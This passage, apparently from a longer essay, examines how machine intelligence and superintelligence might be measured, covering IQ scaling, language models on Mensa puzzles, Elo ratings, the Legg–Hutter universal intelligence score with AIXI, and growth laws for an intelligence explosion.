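More importantly, a mind does things besides sending messages. The machines Hutter describes design better computers, which factories have to build. Outsiders might see only "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter", but they would have reason to suspect that something intelligent was behind it, especially if they had built the first machines themselves. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine that seems very well designed. Even without meeting its makers, we might infer that they were superhumanly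 intelligent.

We could make this inference only if we saw that the machine was good at something. An ant walking across a circuit board cannot tell it from a patterned stone. If the alien machine served a purpose we could not imagine, we might likewise fail to see that it was good at anything. Hutter's conclusion is therefore most plausible for a society that has turned inwards, uses a fixed amount of matter and has stopped dealing with people.

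A machine that still deals with people is much easier to recognise. Someone who loses every game to a chess program knows that it is the better player, even if they can't follow any of its plans. Similarly, a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof that nobody understands. But many important questions have no such test. If a government adopted a foreign policy that a machine recommended for reasons nobody could follow, it would never find out how the alternatives would have turned out. Even after a good result, it could not be sure whether the machine had judged well or been lucky.

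## IQ scores, chess ratings and what their numbers mean

People who talk about superintelligence often want to put a number on it, and they usually use IQ. Psychologists designed IQ to compare people with each other, and above a score of about 195 there is nobody left to compare with. Chess ratings can extend past the best human player, but they also have limits.

### How a test result becomes an IQ

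The makers of an IQ test first give it to a sample of people, often around 2,000, who resemble the general population. They rank the sample by the number of right answers and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The person in the middle gets 100. Someone who beats 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115. Someone who beats 97.7% is two standard deviations above and gets 130. The makers usually do this separately for each age group, so a 75-year-old may need fewer right answers than a 25-year-old to get 100.

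The best of 2,000 people would get an IQ score of about 149. Test makers can assign a higher score only by assuming that the bell curve continues beyond anyone they have tested.

### Why nobody is twice as intelligent

Scales differ in how much arithmetic they allow. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, differences also have meaning, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, as weight does, so one object can weigh twice as much as another. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the point at which water freezes.

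IQ has no true zero either. An IQ of 0 would mean a result 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, not a complete absence of intelligence. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If psychologists had chosen 500 and 100 instead, two people who now score 140 and 70 would score 767 and 300, and the higher score would be 2.6 times the lower one instead of twice as high.

Even the differences between IQ scores are doubtful measures of differences in ability. Suppose the person in the middle of the sample gets 18 answers right, the one who beats 84% gets 20, and the one who beats 97.7% gets 30, which gives them IQs of 100, 115 and 130. The two 15-point gaps are equal because the scoring fits the results to a bell curve, while the gaps in right answers are 2 and 10. Right answers don't provide an interval scale either, since some questions are harder than others, so the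 test establishes only the order of the people who took it.

A ranking of intelligence is enough to identify AI+, which only has to come above the most intelligent human. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a critique of Chalmers for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, objected that telling AI from AI+ or AI++ would require a quantitative measure of intelligence. His objection does apply to AI++, because "far above" refers to the size of a gap.

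### Past the last person

Anyone can work out how rare an IQ score should be by subtracting 100, dividing by 15, and looking up what share of a bell curve lies beyond that many standard deviations.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
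| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 6,455 | 423.67 | 1 in 10<sup>38,980</sup> |

There are about 8 billion people, so if everyone alive took the same test, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 200 would require a population more than nine times as large.

The last row is Bostrom's. His 2014 book imagines that we somehow learn that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. Ordinary tables don't go that far, but when *z*, the number of standard deviations, is large, the share of people above it is very nearly

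e<sup>−z²/2</sup> ÷ (z × √(2π)).

For an IQ of 6,455:

1. *z* is 6,355 ÷ 15, or 423.67.
2. z²/2 is about 89,747. Multiplying by 0.4343 turns a power of *e* into a power of ten, so the top of the fraction is about 10<sup>−38,976.5</sup>.
3. The bottom is 423.67 × 2.507, or about 1,062, which is 10<sup>3.0</sup>.
4. The share is therefore about 10<sup>−38,979.5</sup>, or roughly one person in 10<sup>38,980</sup>.

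If each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe were a person, the cleverest would have an IQ of about 385.

So a score of 6,455 describes a rank in a population that could never exist. Bostrom concluded that we would have no idea what an AI with that score could do. It might not have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because it could be a bundle of special programs for solving test puzzles. Hutter calls a figure like an IQ score "numerical intelligence", to distinguish it from what we would intuitively regard as intelligence.

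A "running quotient" that ranked people by speed would have the same problem as IQ. The fastest sprinter alive would get 195. A car, a jet aircraft and a new sprinter who beat the record by a hundredth of a second would all get more than 195, and the ranking wouldn't distinguish between them. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour avoids this because the result doesn't depend on how fast other people are, but intelligence has no agreed unit of this kind.

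Rarer human achievements can extend the scale a little further. For mathematics, the forum post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates that about one American in 8 million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and converts this to a "Math IQ" of 177. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, so the post gives them a Math IQ of at least 177.

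That figure depends on who enters the Olympiad, and most American children never train for it. If ten times as many could have got a perfect score with the same training, the rarity of the achievement would be one in 800,000, and the Math IQ would fall to 171 without any change in the machines. The method also stops working once machines solve problems that no person can.

The post also reports a friend's proposal to go further and have the machine write the exam. The machine would count as a superintelligence if human experts with all their tools couldn't answer its questions, and the answers were easy to check once revealed. The flaw in this test is that writing a hard question can be much easier than answering one. An ordinary laptop can multiply two secret 500-digit prime numbers and output the product as a factoring problem. No expert could find the factors, but anyone could check them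 by multiplication.

### "10,000 times smarter"

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has been putting numbers on superintelligence for years. In a speech in February 2017, he predicted a computer brain with an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average human, according to Fortune (2017). On the bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>94,593</sup> would score that high. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that Son promised an IQ 1,000 times the average in the same speech, or 100,000, but the tenfold difference doesn't change what anyone should expect the computer to do.

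Son has also changed what he compares AI to. In 2023 he predicted that by 2030 AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity (Fortune, *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, 2023). By the following summer, his figure was 10,000 times as smart as a single human (Daniel, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, 2024). If the intelligence of 8 billion people simply added up, the later prediction would be eight million times smaller than the earlier one, a reduction Son presumably didn't intend.

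Son explained the figure of 10,000 to South Korea's president by saying that "the difference between the human brain and the... goldfish" is 10,000 times, and that AI will compare to us as we compare to goldfish, according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). He may have meant neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion and some small fish have around ten million, so the factor is roughly right for those fish. It is meaningful to say that one brain has twice as many neurons as another, but that doesn't make it twice as intelligent. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Son's 2017 speech also predicted that the "brain cells" in chips would outnumber human neurons in 2018, and no chip of that year was as intelligent as a person.

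A claim like "10,000 times smarter" makes sense when the speaker names a quantity with a true zero. For example, a machine could prove 10,000 times as many theorems in a month, or do the same work for a ten-thousandth of the price. Otherwise, it means only that the speaker expects a very large gap. Son now expects superintelligence within two years, according to 凤凰网's *软银CEO孙正义：超级智能将在两年内到来* (2026), a Chinese report of an American television interview. Nobody will be able to check whether that prediction came true if it includes the factor of 10,000.

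### Machines take the tests

In 2003 Pritam Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a short program that used simple methods to answer common kinds of IQ question. It got a normal human score, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts, but nobody thought it had ordinary human intelligence. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain that such tests assume the candidate "is not simply a collection of specialised algorithms" for IQ questions. A machine could be such a collection and be "next to useless" at anything else.

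The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, thought that machines should take IQ tests. IBM's Watson had just become famous for winning a television quiz, and Detterman wanted a broader test than one specialised contest. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) reply in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that psychologists already use different tests of the same ability for different groups, such as children and disabled people. Psychologists learn whether a test measures an ability by studying a particular group, and can seldom derive this from theory, so evidence that a puzzle measures the ability in adults is not evidence that it does so in machines.

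Today's models do much better than the program of 2003. Every week, the journalist Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI gives more than 30 models an online test from Mensa Norway, part of the high-IQ society. The test has 35 picture puzzles and a 25-minute limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved every puzzle in seven successive attempts, according to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a Chinese news report. TrackingAI converts a perfect result to an IQ of 151. In early 2024, some models solved only six puzzles, about as many as guessing would produce, and scored 64.

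This is real progress at solving puzzles, but the 151 is weaker evidence than it looks. The test reports people's scores only up to 145. Lott extends the scale, giving 148 for one mistake and 151 for none. The report then calculates that only one person in 3,000 is this intelligent, which is correct for a bell curve, but a 35-question quiz can't establish it. Mensa International offers a practice test by the same makers "for entertainment purposes only". Two models with full marks may also differ greatly in ability, since the test has no harder questions to separate them.

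### Have they seen the questions?

The Mensa Norway puzzles have been on the internet for years, so language models may have learned from them. The report that announced the perfect scores also prints the answer to question 33, which only two models had solved. A model could score well by recall, much like Good's chess program with its stored opening trap. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a more general version of the problem, the "big switch", in which a program recognises which problem it faces and runs a ready-made solution. Even a program that has never seen a particular question may therefore contain its designers' knowledge of that kind of question.

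TrackingAI keeps a second set of questions offline to make this less likely. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 offline and Claude 5 Fable 130, according to Taiwan's ETtoday in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public test, as reported in September, was 145.

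The high offline scores make it unlikely that recall of particular answers explains most of the recent improvement, though the models were certainly trained on many puzzles of the same type. The gap between the two tests, 31 points for one model and 9 for a newer one, is weaker evidence. We would expect the gap to shrink if the newer model depended less on having seen the questions, but it doesn't measure memorisation, because the tests contain different puzzles and the offline test may just be harder.

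### Does a question measure the same thing in a model?

A test question may measure different abilities in a person and a machine, even if it has never leaked. Asking a person to repeat a spoken list of digits in reverse tests short-term memory. A language model that receives the digits as text can refer back to them as it answers, so the task tests something else. Some models on TrackingAI get the Mensa puzzles as written descriptions, so they don't have to interpret the images.

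A question has what psychologists call *measurement invariance* if equally able people from two groups have the same chance of answering it correctly. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must check for this before they treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's. One check is whether the questions have the same relative difficulty in both groups. Two models solved question 33 of the Mensa test, while five solved question 35. If people of varied ability found question 35 harder, at least one of the two questions would lack measurement invariance between people and models.

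The check has failed for personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, so their answers didn't group into personality traits as people's answers do. This shows that a test with a long record among people can stop working when given to a machine. It doesn't prove that reasoning puzzles fail too, because a puzzle has a right answer that a model can't reach just by agreeing.

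In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposes some conditions for a test that both people and machines could take. It shouldn't depend on knowledge that only people acquire, and it shouldn't reward machines for advantages unrelated to intelligence, such as fast reactions. A 25-minute limit is hard to reconcile with the second condition, because the amount of thinking a model can do in that time depends on how much hardware its owner provides.

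The best defence of IQ tests is that they help predict performance outside the test. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) considers them unsuitable for machines but accepts that they are fairly good at predicting which people will do better at intellectual tasks in real life. An employer can use half an hour of puzzles to judge something about how quickly an applicant will learn a job that involves no puzzles. IQ's lack of a true zero doesn't matter here, because predicting who will do better requires only a ranking.

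But the prediction relies on the correlations among human abilities. In 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard IQ test. It got full marks for vocabulary and did equally well on general information and finding similarities, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. Its verbal IQ was 155, a score that fewer than one person in 8,000 reaches. Yet 网易 reports that it couldn't name the father of Sebastian's children. A person with that score would almost certainly have seen that the answer is Sebastian.

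Newer models answer such riddles easily. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so IQ scores are somewhat useful for comparing models. But a model that scores 130 can't necessarily do everything a person with an IQ of 130 can do.

### Chess ratings

The Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. It ranks nobody within a population. Instead, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result when they meet. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player's expected score per game is

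1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

After each game, the system adjusts both ratings according to the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player rated 1,600 who meets one rated 1,400 is expected to score 0.76 points. A loss falls short of this by 0.76, and the system multiplies the shortfall by a fixed number, say 20, so the player's rating drops by about 15 points. A win exceeds the expectation by only 0.24 and adds about 5 points. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

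This procedure can also rate computer programs. A program that beats the world champion gets a higher rating than the champion, and a program that beats the first program gets a higher one still. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014. The leading programs have ratings above 3,500, on lists based mostly on games between programs. If the human and computer lists used the same scale, which is only roughly true, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about three points in a hundred games against such a program.

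Differences between chess ratings have a definite meaning, but ratios of ratings don't. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a program rated 3,600 is not one and a half times as good as a player rated 2,400. Each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. In this sense, a program "10,000 times better" at chess than the world champion would be rated 1,600 points higher, which would give Son's number a meaning, but only for chess.

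A rating can mislead if results don't follow a single order. If player A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the system will give all three equal ratings and wrongly predict an even contest between any two of them. Chess results follow a single order closely enough that this matters little, but results in business or war may not.

Draws limit how high a rating can go. A player who draws one game in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the rest scores 5%. That corresponds to a gap of about 510 points, so the perfect player's rating can't settle more than that above the weaker player's. If the weaker player draws one game in a hundred, the limit is about 920 points. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, because two careful players always draw. A superintelligence and a careful ten-year-old who played only each other would have the same rating.

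Hutter notes that the perfect strategy in chess is to search every line of play to the end of the game, which takes far too much computation for any real machine. Programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it. As they do, the strongest will draw more of their games with each other, and their ratings will bunch together. Small rating differences at the top may then mean that chess leaves little room for improvement, even if one program has much more computing power or would be much better at something else.

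A test can have the advantage of chess ratings if it treats each question as an opponent. Psychologists already do this with *item response theory*, which Hernández-Orallo describes. It gives every question a difficulty and every candidate an ability, and predicts the chance of a right answer from the difference between them. If guessing doesn't help and every question separates strong candidates from weak ones equally well, the formula has the same form as Elo's. Like other scores based on difficulty, this one can go above the human range, but only while someone can supply harder questions and check the answers. Chess doesn't have this limit, because each new program is a harder opponent for the others and the rules decide who has won.

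Language models also have Elo-style ratings. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's best model at 1,503 and OpenAI's at 1,481. A 22-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time. The ratings have no built-in maximum, but a model's rating would not rise if its answers improved in ways voters couldn't recognise.

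## A mathematical measure meant for any possible agent

An IQ score depends on who else took the test, and a chess rating depends on the player's opponents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score that depends on neither, so in principle it could apply to a worm, a person and a machine far more intelligent than either. They started from dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

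An agent here is anything that receives information and acts on it. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess. Chess or running a company would also fit this scheme if someone can put a number on each outcome.

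### The formula

The score of an agent, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. It is a measure of complexity.
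- Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment, meaning every environment that some program could produce. There are infinitely many.

The term 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The weight is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights are the chances of separate outcomes and can't add up to more than 1.

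Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because the total has to be finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

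A simple environment isn't necessarily an easy one. A very complicated environment might pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

Unlike Good's definition, this formula can rank two machines with opposite strengths, because it fixes how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation. Chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in the others.

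### AIXI and the ceiling

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>.
2. After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
3. For each possible action, it works out the future reward it can expect, averaged over all the hypotheses.
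4. It takes the action with the highest average.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Programs can only approximate it.

AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by answering yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

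The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always give the full reward and others never give any. The highest possible score is AIXI's, which is slightly below 1.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, but its zero is partly a convention, so the ratio between two scores depends on how rewards are scaled. If every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which the rewards are reversed, an agent that acts at random scores about 0.5. Suppose a person scores 0.6 and a machine 0.8, a third more. If rewards ran from −1 to 1 instead, the random agent would score about 0, the person 0.2 and the machine 0.6, three times the person's score. On this second scale, a machine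 could be "10,000 times smarter" than a person only if the person scored below 0.0001, barely better than random.

Hutter suspects that people are well below the upper limit of intelligence, because people are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and there is no good reason to think that the series ends with people. But he also notes that behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once we identify the right goal, so people may already be nearly perfect at achieving their goals. This second argument would make any agent look nearly perfect, because any behaviour, such as staring at a wall all day, is perfect for some goal. Nobody has measured a human score. Legg and Hutter think it might not be much higher than that of some learning programs, because the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

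Even if people are close to the ceiling, a tiny difference in score could be enormously important. Hutter compares it, a little apologetically, to a race that someone wins by a split second. The weights provide a stronger reason. Suppose that the shortest program for a world as rich as ours has 1,000 bits. The weight of that world is then about 10<sup>−301</sup>. A machine that achieved everything there, where people achieved nothing, would gain less than that from it. So the ceiling doesn't rule out an explosion that would transform our world. (Hutter also shows that one can remove a ceiling just by rescaling the scores.)

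### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This change is small relative to K when programs are very long. But the score uses 2<sup>−K</sup>, so a change of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million.

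Changing the program lengths by two bits is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that agent A is good with lists and agent B is good at reasoning from rules. In a list-based environment, A's expected reward is 0.9 and B's is 0.3. In a rule-based one, A's is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. They do equally well everywhere else. In a programming language convenient for lists, the shortest program for the list-based environment has 3 bits and the shortest for the rule-based one has 5. In a language convenient for rules, the two lengths are swapped.

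| | Weight of lists | Weight of rules | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List language | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Rule language | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

A is more intelligent in the list language and B in the rule language, though neither agent has changed. Real programs would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to all of them would shrink both agents' scores from these environments by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

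Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. They take AIXI, with its starting weights based on one language, and note its first action. They then choose another language in which, say, 99.9% of randomly produced programs create the same environment. In that environment, AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The new language doesn't have to be clumsy, since the ordinary environments keep a thousandth of their former weight, equivalent to making their programs about ten bits longer.

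They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter show that a superintelligence can't do better than a person in some environments and at least as well in all the others. If it could, it would rank higher in every language. But whenever two agents would act differently in the same situation, some computable environment rewards one of them for its choice and punishes the other. No machine can surpass people at everything if "everything" includes all computable environments, so Good's definition makes sense only for a narrower list of activities.

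Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that the language can affect the ranking, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. They also suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test, so that a good learner could discover that its usual first action was bad. But practice wouldn't help every agent. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI whose starting weights make it expect zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed routine. It keeps to the routine unless it already expects very little reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out that it was wrong.

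The languages in these proofs are contrived, and we could exclude them if we knew what made a language natural. Requiring a short translation into some standard language doesn't help, because someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter report that the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by favouring languages that other languages can simulate with short programs, but the calculation had no stable solution. The proofs show that "more intelligent" has no meaning on this measure until someone has chosen a language, though they don't show that ordinary languages would give very different comparisons of a person and a worm.

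### Practical versions

The score can't be computed exactly, so researchers have tried to estimate it from samples. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in BF, a language with only eight commands, and used each program that passed some basic checks as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling itself gives their environments more weight. Each program ran twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

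They tested six kinds of agent, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning programs, and an approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation learned slowly, however, and lost its lead in shorter trials. Small changes to the language didn't affect the results much. This is encouraging, but the test used only one basic language, and agents of such different sophistication are easy to rank.

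In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to 20 people from a university department (PhD students, researchers and teachers) and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard program that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

Each test had seven environments of three to nine cells. The player moved between cells, as did two other characters, Good and Evil, which each repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards of up to 1 in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative rewards as low as −1. The player had to tell Good from Evil and predict where Good would go next. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so their appearance did not identify Evil. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350.

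| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

An agent that moved at random would average zero, so both had learned something. The difference between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and the data are compatible with people being slightly better. Both did worse when the movements of Good and Evil were more complex.

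Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't regard Q-learning as very intelligent, and they concluded that their test was probably not general enough. Q-learning also had an advantage because they had chosen its settings from 400 combinations, after trying each for 1,000 sessions in environments of this kind. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' random patterns favoured algorithms. People might do better in larger environments that rewarded planning or the use of earlier experience, but some participants already found the hardest patterns very difficult.

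The result could be evidence that people aren't much better than Q-learning in the simple environments that dominate the score. If so, the score doesn't measure whatever lets people, but not Q-learning, build computers. It is reasonable to reject the test because it ranks people too low, but doing so relies on a prior idea of intelligence that the formula was supposed to replace.

### Computing cost

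Under the formula, an agent's score doesn't depend on how much computing it does. An agent could score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, or how much intelligence an agent gets from a given amount of computing, as a separate and important question.

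This is a sensible way to define intelligence, but it doesn't account for the resources needed to achieve it. Those resources matter for an explosion because Good's chain of machines continues only if people or machines have enough to build the next one. According to Genewein and colleagues, straightforward approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for each equal gain in intelligence.

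The formula also doesn't account for speed, because the environment waits for the agent's next action however long it takes. Two agents that always act in the same way have the same score, even if one is a million times faster. A speed explosion alone would therefore leave the score unchanged. Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent.

### Which tasks should count?

Most computable environments have nothing to do with human life. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection has some merit, because simplicity is a good starting assumption for an agent learning which environment it is in, but it doesn't tell us which environments are most important to do well in. For example, a cure for cancer is valuable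 even if the program needed to describe the human body is very long.

The logician Samuel Alexander objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the ones that don't. The figure of 100 is questionable, because each long program has a tiny weight but there are vastly more long programs than short ones, so their total weight depends on the programming language. Still, all the weights add up to at most 1, so the environments beyond some length must together count for almost nothing.

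Researchers have proposed several ways to bring the weights closer to real life. *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page of anYnt, a research project on such tests, lists a proposed "Darwin–Wallace distribution" meant to make the environments more realistic. Legg and Veness suggest using a complex language that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Each challenge's weight would then reflect how likely an agent was to meet it. They add that such a language would be much harder to develop. It would also make the score's dependence on language a way to choose what to measure instead of a defect, but the score would no longer be neutral between all possible agents.

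Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, make only limited use of the score, which they describe as "not literal". They use it to support their view of intelligence as a continuum, with AIXI at the far end. For anyone who thinks the set of all computable tasks is too broad, they suggest counting only tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight.

They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so one should compare it with the method that trained the model, or give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised method might do better on particular benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only when the set of tasks becomes broad enough. This role for the formula is modest but defensible, since it describes what greater breadth leads to and isn't meant to measure any existing machine.

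### Measures without a ceiling

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a different measure in 2011, partly because the Legg–Hutter score gives more credit for easy environments than for difficult ones. He arranged environments in an endless series of increasingly difficult levels and defined an agent's intelligence as the number of the highest level it can pass. An agent can therefore always have a more intelligent successor, and success in easy environments can't make up for failure in hard ones.

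Alexander later suggested measuring an idealised machine by how far it can count past infinity. Mathematicians extend the whole numbers with *ordinals*. One ordinal comes after all the whole numbers, another comes after that, and so on through ever larger infinities. A machine is more intelligent on this measure if it can recognise descriptions of larger ordinals, and for any such machine, another could recognise descriptions of even larger ones.

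These measures avoid the ceiling, but they are only ordinal. If someone inserted nine new ones between each neighbouring pair of Hibbard's levels, an agent that used to rise by one level would rise by ten without having learned anything more.

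## What it means for intelligence to grow, accelerate or explode

If each machine designs a better one, scores on any reasonable test will rise. People who argue about an intelligence explosion also want to know whether the scores rise by equal amounts, by equal percentages, or so fast that they would become infinite in a finite time. The answer depends partly on the machines and partly on the scale used to score them.

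### Three laws of growth

Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machine on some scale. One equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = k × I<sup>p</sup>.

The left side is how fast *I* is rising, and *k* is a positive constant. The exponent *p* determines how much current intelligence speeds up further growth. If *p* is 0, current intelligence has no effect, and growth is *linear*. If *p* is 1, a machine with twice the intelligence improves twice as fast, and growth is *exponential*. If *p* is above 1, growth is *hyperbolic*. The table starts each curve at 1, with *k* equal to 0.1 per year.

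| Years | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last column. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the one before. When *p* is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When *p* is 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. The first takes 5 years, so all of them together take 10. When *p* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many would take an infinite time.

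That time can still be long. A curve that starts at *I*<sub>0</sub> reaches infinity after *I*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*p*</sup> ÷ (*k* × (*p* − 1)) years. With the same starting point and the same *k*, a *p* of 1.1 gives 100 years instead of 10.

Exponential growth accelerates in that it adds more points each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. People who say that AI progress is accelerating usually mean that this rate is rising too, which requires growth faster than exponential.

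### The same machines on other scales

Suppose a laboratory builds one machine a year, and the first four score 1, 2, 4 and 8. One researcher reports the base-2 logarithm of each score, and another reports 2 raised to the power of the score.

| Year | Score | Logarithm of the score | 2 to the power of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 256 |

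The three columns of scores are for the same machines, but the scores grow exponentially in the first, linearly in the second and faster than exponentially in the third.

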